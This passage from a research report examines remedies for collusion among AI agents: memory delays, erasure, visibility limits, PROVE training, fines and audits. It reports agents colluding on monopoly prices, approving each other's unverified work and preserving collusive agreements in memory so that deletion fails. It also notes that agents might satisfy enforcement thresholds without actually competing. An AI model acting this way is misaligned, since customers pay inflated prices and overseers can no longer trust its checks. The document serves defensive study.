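Competition law mostly does not prohibit tacit collusion, so a remedy may have to come from the companies that build agents and the platforms where agents trade, which control much of what an agent can remember. The difficulty is removing the memory that supports collusion while keeping the memory that supports honest trade.

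### Delay hinders both

The simplest restriction is delay. Suppose a platform publishes every move late, so that other agents can respond to a defection only L rounds after it starts. As with RealPage's 12-month delay, grim trigger still deters defection if

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T, R and P are again the payoffs from defecting alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The table shows how a longer delay raises the lowest δ.

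| Case | Lowest δ, L = 1 | Lowest δ, L = 5 | Longest delay at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of clean data | 0.50 | 0.87 | 13 rounds |
| Four sellers, monopoly price of 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 11 rounds |
| Four sellers, price of 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 26 rounds |
| Help worth five times its cost | 0.20 | 0.72 | 31 rounds |

A delay of five rounds makes the data exchange and the monopoly price harder to sustain by almost the same amount. At a δ of 0.95, a delay of 12 or 13 rounds would prevent the monopoly price but not the data exchange. The sellers could still fall back on a price of 1.60, which gives them about half of the extra monopoly profit. The traders have no such fallback, because agreeing to clean only half of the data would halve both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment, which makes the exchange no easier to sustain. A delay of 14 to 26 rounds would therefore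 end the data exchange and leave the sellers with a partial cartel.

The delay would have to be very long to prevent collusion between real firms. A company that discounts profits by 10% a year would keep to the monopoly price unless its rivals took more than five years to respond to a price cut, and the rivals would notice their lost sales well before that.

The formula includes only the payoffs of the agents that might cheat each other, not their customers' losses. A rule about how much agents remember, or how soon, therefore favours relationships in which cheating is not very tempting, whether or not those relationships harm anyone else.

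### Changing what agents remember

Designers can also change the content of a record or who has access to it. Few of these designs have had a direct test.

| Design | Helpful cooperation | Collusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only one or two rounds | Often higher than with long records | One round is enough for price collusion | Partners with longer memories can exploit the agent |
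| Summarise or forget selectively | Untested | Advice drawn from past markets steadied prices | A summary can preserve the harmful lesson |
| Hide competitors' conduct | Survives if buyers still see suppliers' records | Prices fell in one experiment | Competitors can look at public prices |
| Erase everything | Agents have to rebuild it | Ends some kinds, at least for a time | New sellers may start with high prices |
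| Erase one part | Untested | Usually continues | The same lesson remains elsewhere |
| Remember partners but not competitors | Survives in principle | Untested | One company can be both |

The language models that Liu and colleagues tested cooperated most when they saw a record of only one or two rounds. But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers needed only one round of memory to collude, so cutting a record from 80 rounds to two would probably help traders cooperate without lowering prices. In a small test, short records did eventually stop GPT-6-Luna agents from approving each other's unverified work. Luo and colleagues, who developed the training method PROVE, object that restricting history removes the memory that makes long-running agents useful.

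Selective forgetting might avoid that drawback. Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost cooperation by replacing old rounds with invented cooperative ones, but they leave real forgetting and summaries to future work. Forgetting at random would not preserve cooperation while preventing collusion. If a shared record lost nine out of ten defections, the data exchange would need a δ of at least 0.91 and the monopoly price at least 0.93, so both could still be sustained at 0.95.

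To prevent collusion, a summary could leave out certain topics, such as how a rival responds to price cuts. Tian's experiment suggests that this is difficult, because the advice passed between markets made collusion more stable even though it could not include specific prices.

Forgetting may also be unnecessary for some models. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates. They take this to mean that stronger models can cooperate despite a history of defection. But in several of these games hardly any agents had defected, so many of the mentions must have been about possible future defections.

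### Choosing who can see a record

A buyer needs to know which sellers delivered clean data, but a seller doesn't need its competitors' price history to do honest work. A platform could therefore show a seller's record to buyers and hide it from other sellers. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, hiding a rival's prices from one seller lowered the average price.

A seller can still see a rival's prices by visiting the rival's shop, as any customer can. Hiding prices from everyone would prevent this, but then customers couldn't compare prices and buy from the cheaper seller.

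Reputation might still work if customers see less of the record. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, agents cooperated less when they saw a richer record of their partners' past. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting that record. A short verdict that everyone reads the same way may work better than a full history.

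### Erasing a record

Fully erasing the agents' memory ended the approval of unverified work in every pair that Cahyono tested, provided the reward had stopped. It would also erase what honest partners had learned about each other, so they would have to start again.

Partial erasure does less harm than full erasure but is unreliable, and its effect can depend on how the collusion began. When Cahyono deleted the messages between Gemini agents, pairs that had drifted into approving unverified work continued in 22% of episodes, while pairs that had explicitly agreed to do so continued in 96%, probably because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in their memory. With GPT-6-Luna, deleting either the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts left some collusion, but deleting both reduced it to 3%. To remove a lesson, an operator has to find every place where the agent has recorded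 it.

### Different rules for partners and competitors

The most direct way to separate cooperation from collusion is to let an agent remember its suppliers and customers but not its competitors. The closest evidence comes from games in which Liu and colleagues gave one agent a longer record than its partner, but those games had no competitors.

The rule can fail when the same company is both a partner and a competitor. Suppose two firms exchange data and also sell to the same customers. Their agents can see each other's current price but keep no price history. One agent could respond to a low price by sending uncleaned data that day. Both agents remember that exchange, so the punishment can continue after the low price is no longer visible. If a firm gains more from the data exchange than from undercutting, it may keep its price high to protect the exchange, so the memory that the rule allows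 can sustain collusion.

Companies can avoid this by running separate agents for purchasing and pricing, with no shared notes. Someone would then have to check that employees, shared databases or a common supervisor did not pass the information between them.

### Training agents to resist what they remember

PROVE changes how the agent responds to its memory and leaves the memory itself unchanged. Luo and colleagues tested it in the checking game. The rule in that game requires a complete log before agents accept work, but the log is too long to send, so feedback teaches agents to accept work without it.

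The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original feedback, but they were trained with a different reward.

| Evidence | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, partner's work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, partner's work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, it makes no difference whether the unchecked work was right. A penalty for approving faulty work would be less dependable, because how large it must be depends on how often partners make mistakes. The extra penalty has to be about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict if partners are right 87% of the time, and 196 times if they are right 99% of the time.

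On ten task sequences that the model had not seen in training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents' success rate on their own tasks stayed about the same, going from 87.0% to 86.5%. To protect this ability, the training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. Without that reward, the success rate was 80.8% after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

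The trained agents kept their full memory and received more misleading feedback than before training, because they rejected more often. After being wrongly corrected, they wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the original model. Only 9% of these reflections led to an unverified acceptance in the next episode, down from 72%.

When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, it accepted unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. In a version of the game where logs could be sent, both the trained and the original model accepted about 92% of work once the complete log had arrived, so the trained agents had not learned to reject everything.

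This is the best evidence so far that an agent can keep a long memory without using it to collude. However, the training and tests used only one game and one kind of rule. The method needs a rule that states what evidence a decision requires, and a check that the agents can't influence. A company could use the method for code that has to pass a test before approval. Pricing has no similar rule, because no document shows that a price of 1.80 is acceptable and 1.90 is not.

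Training can also change a pricing agent's preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to balance its payoff against a moral rule, which judges an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When instructions encouraged high prices, the original model charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less and the moral version charged least, though still above the competitive price. When instructions stressed competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive level.

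The moral version's low prices are surprising because, if only the sellers' interests matter, asking what would happen if every seller charged the same price leads to the monopoly price. The model may have learned to consider customers too, but the training games had no customers, so it is hard to predict when it would do so.

### Warnings, hidden damages and an extra seller

A regulator could change what pricing agents earn instead of retraining them. Garra (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues. Garra used both versions of Fish and colleagues' instructions, the first of which led to higher prices, and ran each combination seven times.

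One intervention warned the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market. Another deducted expected damages from their profits. The deduction grew with the seller's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents saw only their profit after the deduction and did not know the formula. The last added a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47.

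| Intervention | Competitive price | Average price, first version | Average price, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden damages | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Extra seller | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

If both sellers charged the average price under the first version, the collusion index Δ would be about 0.78 without an intervention, 0.38 with the warning and 0.13 with damages. Damages lowered prices even though Garra found no clear sign in the agents' plans that they had noticed a regulator. The agents apparently learned that high prices earned less. They may have needed memory for this, since an agent that can't compare past profits can't learn which prices the damages made unprofitable.

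The extra seller lowered prices most, but it also took customers, as any new competitor would, so the experiment can't show how much of the price drop came from disrupting collusion. A regulator is also unlikely to set up a seller in every market where prices look high. With only seven runs and one model, the ranking of the interventions is tentative.

Damages are more practical, but Garra could calculate the exact amount because the experiment fixed every seller's costs and customers' demand. A real regulator would have to estimate both, and if its estimates were too low, it would penalise sellers for competing normally.

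### Fines for dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforcement in the market of Lin and colleagues, where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. The study tested three models and the three possible pairings, with 90 runs per condition. Under enforcement, a separate program looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Every agent could read the rules and its current status.

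Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without any rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The ban seemed to make collusion worse for GPT-5 Mini, whose average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale of 0 to 4. Together with Garra's results, these findings suggest that telling agents not to collude is much less effective than making collusion unprofitable.

A fine deters a firm if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' main setting, each firm earns 356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing. The lowest fine takes 630 of the 1,800 a firm earns when the market is divided, so the program would have to impose it in at least 57% of rounds. At the 75% rate, it would have to do so in about 26%.

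The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms did not simply read the rules and comply.

The study also measured success by much the same signs that triggered the fines, which were how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. If two firms each produced both goods but kept total output at the monopoly level, they would get a low collusion score while customers paid the full monopoly price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the thresholds without competing. They would need to compare prices to rule this out, because the lower profits they report could come partly from the fines themselves.

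### One seller that does not join in

Collusion might also break down if one seller follows a simple rule that ignores the others' expectations. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest of N sellers. The sellers have no costs, so the competitive price is about 0, and the monopoly price is 1. The sellers start in an equilibrium, then one switches to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have. The paper uses this seller to model a person who sets prices by hand.

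If the sellers threaten to charge 0 after any price cut, the switch makes the price collapse. But they can use a milder threat. When all of them charge 1, each gets 1/N of the profit, so a threat to charge 1/N is enough to make undercutting pointless. After the switch, the price then falls only to about 1/N. With carefully chosen random prices as the threat, it can stay near

(1 + ln N) / N

This is 0.60 with four sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium does better than a constant multiple of this, as long as the seller that switches earned no more than the median profit. A no-regret seller captures a good part of any profit available from undercutting, so if prices stayed high after the switch, the seller would earn more than before, and the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

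When M sellers (two or more) use no-regret algorithms, the long-run price is at most about M/e^(M−1), regardless of who they are or what the other sellers do. This bound is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

When only one seller switches to a no-regret algorithm, the price can still stay close to 1 if that seller was the most profitable before the switch. It can also stay there, however many sellers there are, if the others adapt their strategies afterwards, as language-model agents that remember the market could. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add that if the first seller in a market uses a strict version of a no-regret algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level whenever the next seller's strategy earns it at least as much as random pricing would.

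A platform could avoid this by testing every seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on swap regret, the stricter of the two standards for pricing algorithms. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that two sellers can both pass the weaker test, which compares a seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned, and still charge high prices. They can't charge high prices if both pass the stricter test, and a seller that manipulates another into high prices fails it.

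The audit tests prices and does not require access to an agent's notes or model. However, the platform has to know each seller's costs and how many units that seller would have sold at other prices.

### Judging by who bears the cost

These remedies target collusion directly, but a platform that wants to protect helpful reciprocity also has to distinguish it from collusion. Tewolde argues that evaluations should measure who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. The exchange of clean data passes this test, but the monopoly price in Lee's market does not, because buyers lose more than the sellers gain.

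To apply this test, a platform would have to identify the people outside the relationship and estimate how they would have fared without it. The test should count losses to customers and to the people the agents work for, but not to rivals that offered a worse deal. When a buyer rewards a reliable supplier with more orders, other suppliers lose business through ordinary competition.

The next obstacle is that a platform usually can't observe sellers' costs. In Lee's market, a price of 1.60 is well above the competitive level if each unit costs 1, but it is the competitive price if each unit costs 1.27. To hide collusion, sellers would only have to overstate their costs by about a quarter.

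It is also hard to know what would have happened without the agents' memory. A platform could rerun a market with new agents, but in Cahyono's pricing test the new sellers opened above the monopoly price. Compared with those prices, collusion might appear to make goods cheaper.

When two agents approve each other's work without checking it, the employer loses nothing in the 87% of episodes in which the work is right. A platform that reviewed these episodes one by one would usually see two agents working efficiently. To detect the occasional harm, it would have to estimate the expected loss from faulty work that gets through, by independently checking a random sample.

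The test works best when the platform already knows the parties' roles. The platform could then let buyers and suppliers keep long records of each other, and look more closely at reciprocity between sellers with the same customers or between an agent and its reviewer. This would catch many obvious cases without requiring an estimate of costs, but the platform would still need to consider companies with more than one role individually.

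### Contracts and mediators

Agents might not need memory to cooperate. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediators, which change the payoffs or choices in the current round, produced more cooperation than either repetition or reputation.

Suppose the two agents in the data exchange sign a contract under which an agent that sends uncleaned data pays the other 1.5. If only one agent defects, it now earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The agent that cooperated also earns 1.5, instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other agent does, even between strangers that will never meet again.

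A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Each agent may delegate to the mediator, which sends clean data on an agent's behalf if both have delegated and uncleaned data if only one has. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise.

Sellers could also use these tools to collude. A contract that charged any seller 0.16 per potential customer for pricing below 2.05 would more than cancel the 0.154 gain from the best undercut. Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem for all four mechanisms that applies to any outcome every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, including the monopoly price. Tewolde says there is ongoing work on whether the mechanisms also make harmful collusion easier.

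A contract has the advantage of setting its terms before anyone acts on them. A platform can refuse to enforce a price agreement between competitors, and a court can read it. Both have much less to inspect when competitors only have a habit of matching price cuts.

Refusing such contracts would not stop sellers from colluding through memory. But if contracts protect honest trade, a platform can restrict memory with less harm to that trade. It could limit what sellers store about each other's prices while traders rely on enforceable terms.

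This only works for conduct that someone can verify. A program can check whether a file arrived on time or contains missing values, and then transfer the payment. It can't easily check whether a consultant's agent gave careful advice or looked hard enough for a security flaw. Buyers of such services still need to remember who served them well.
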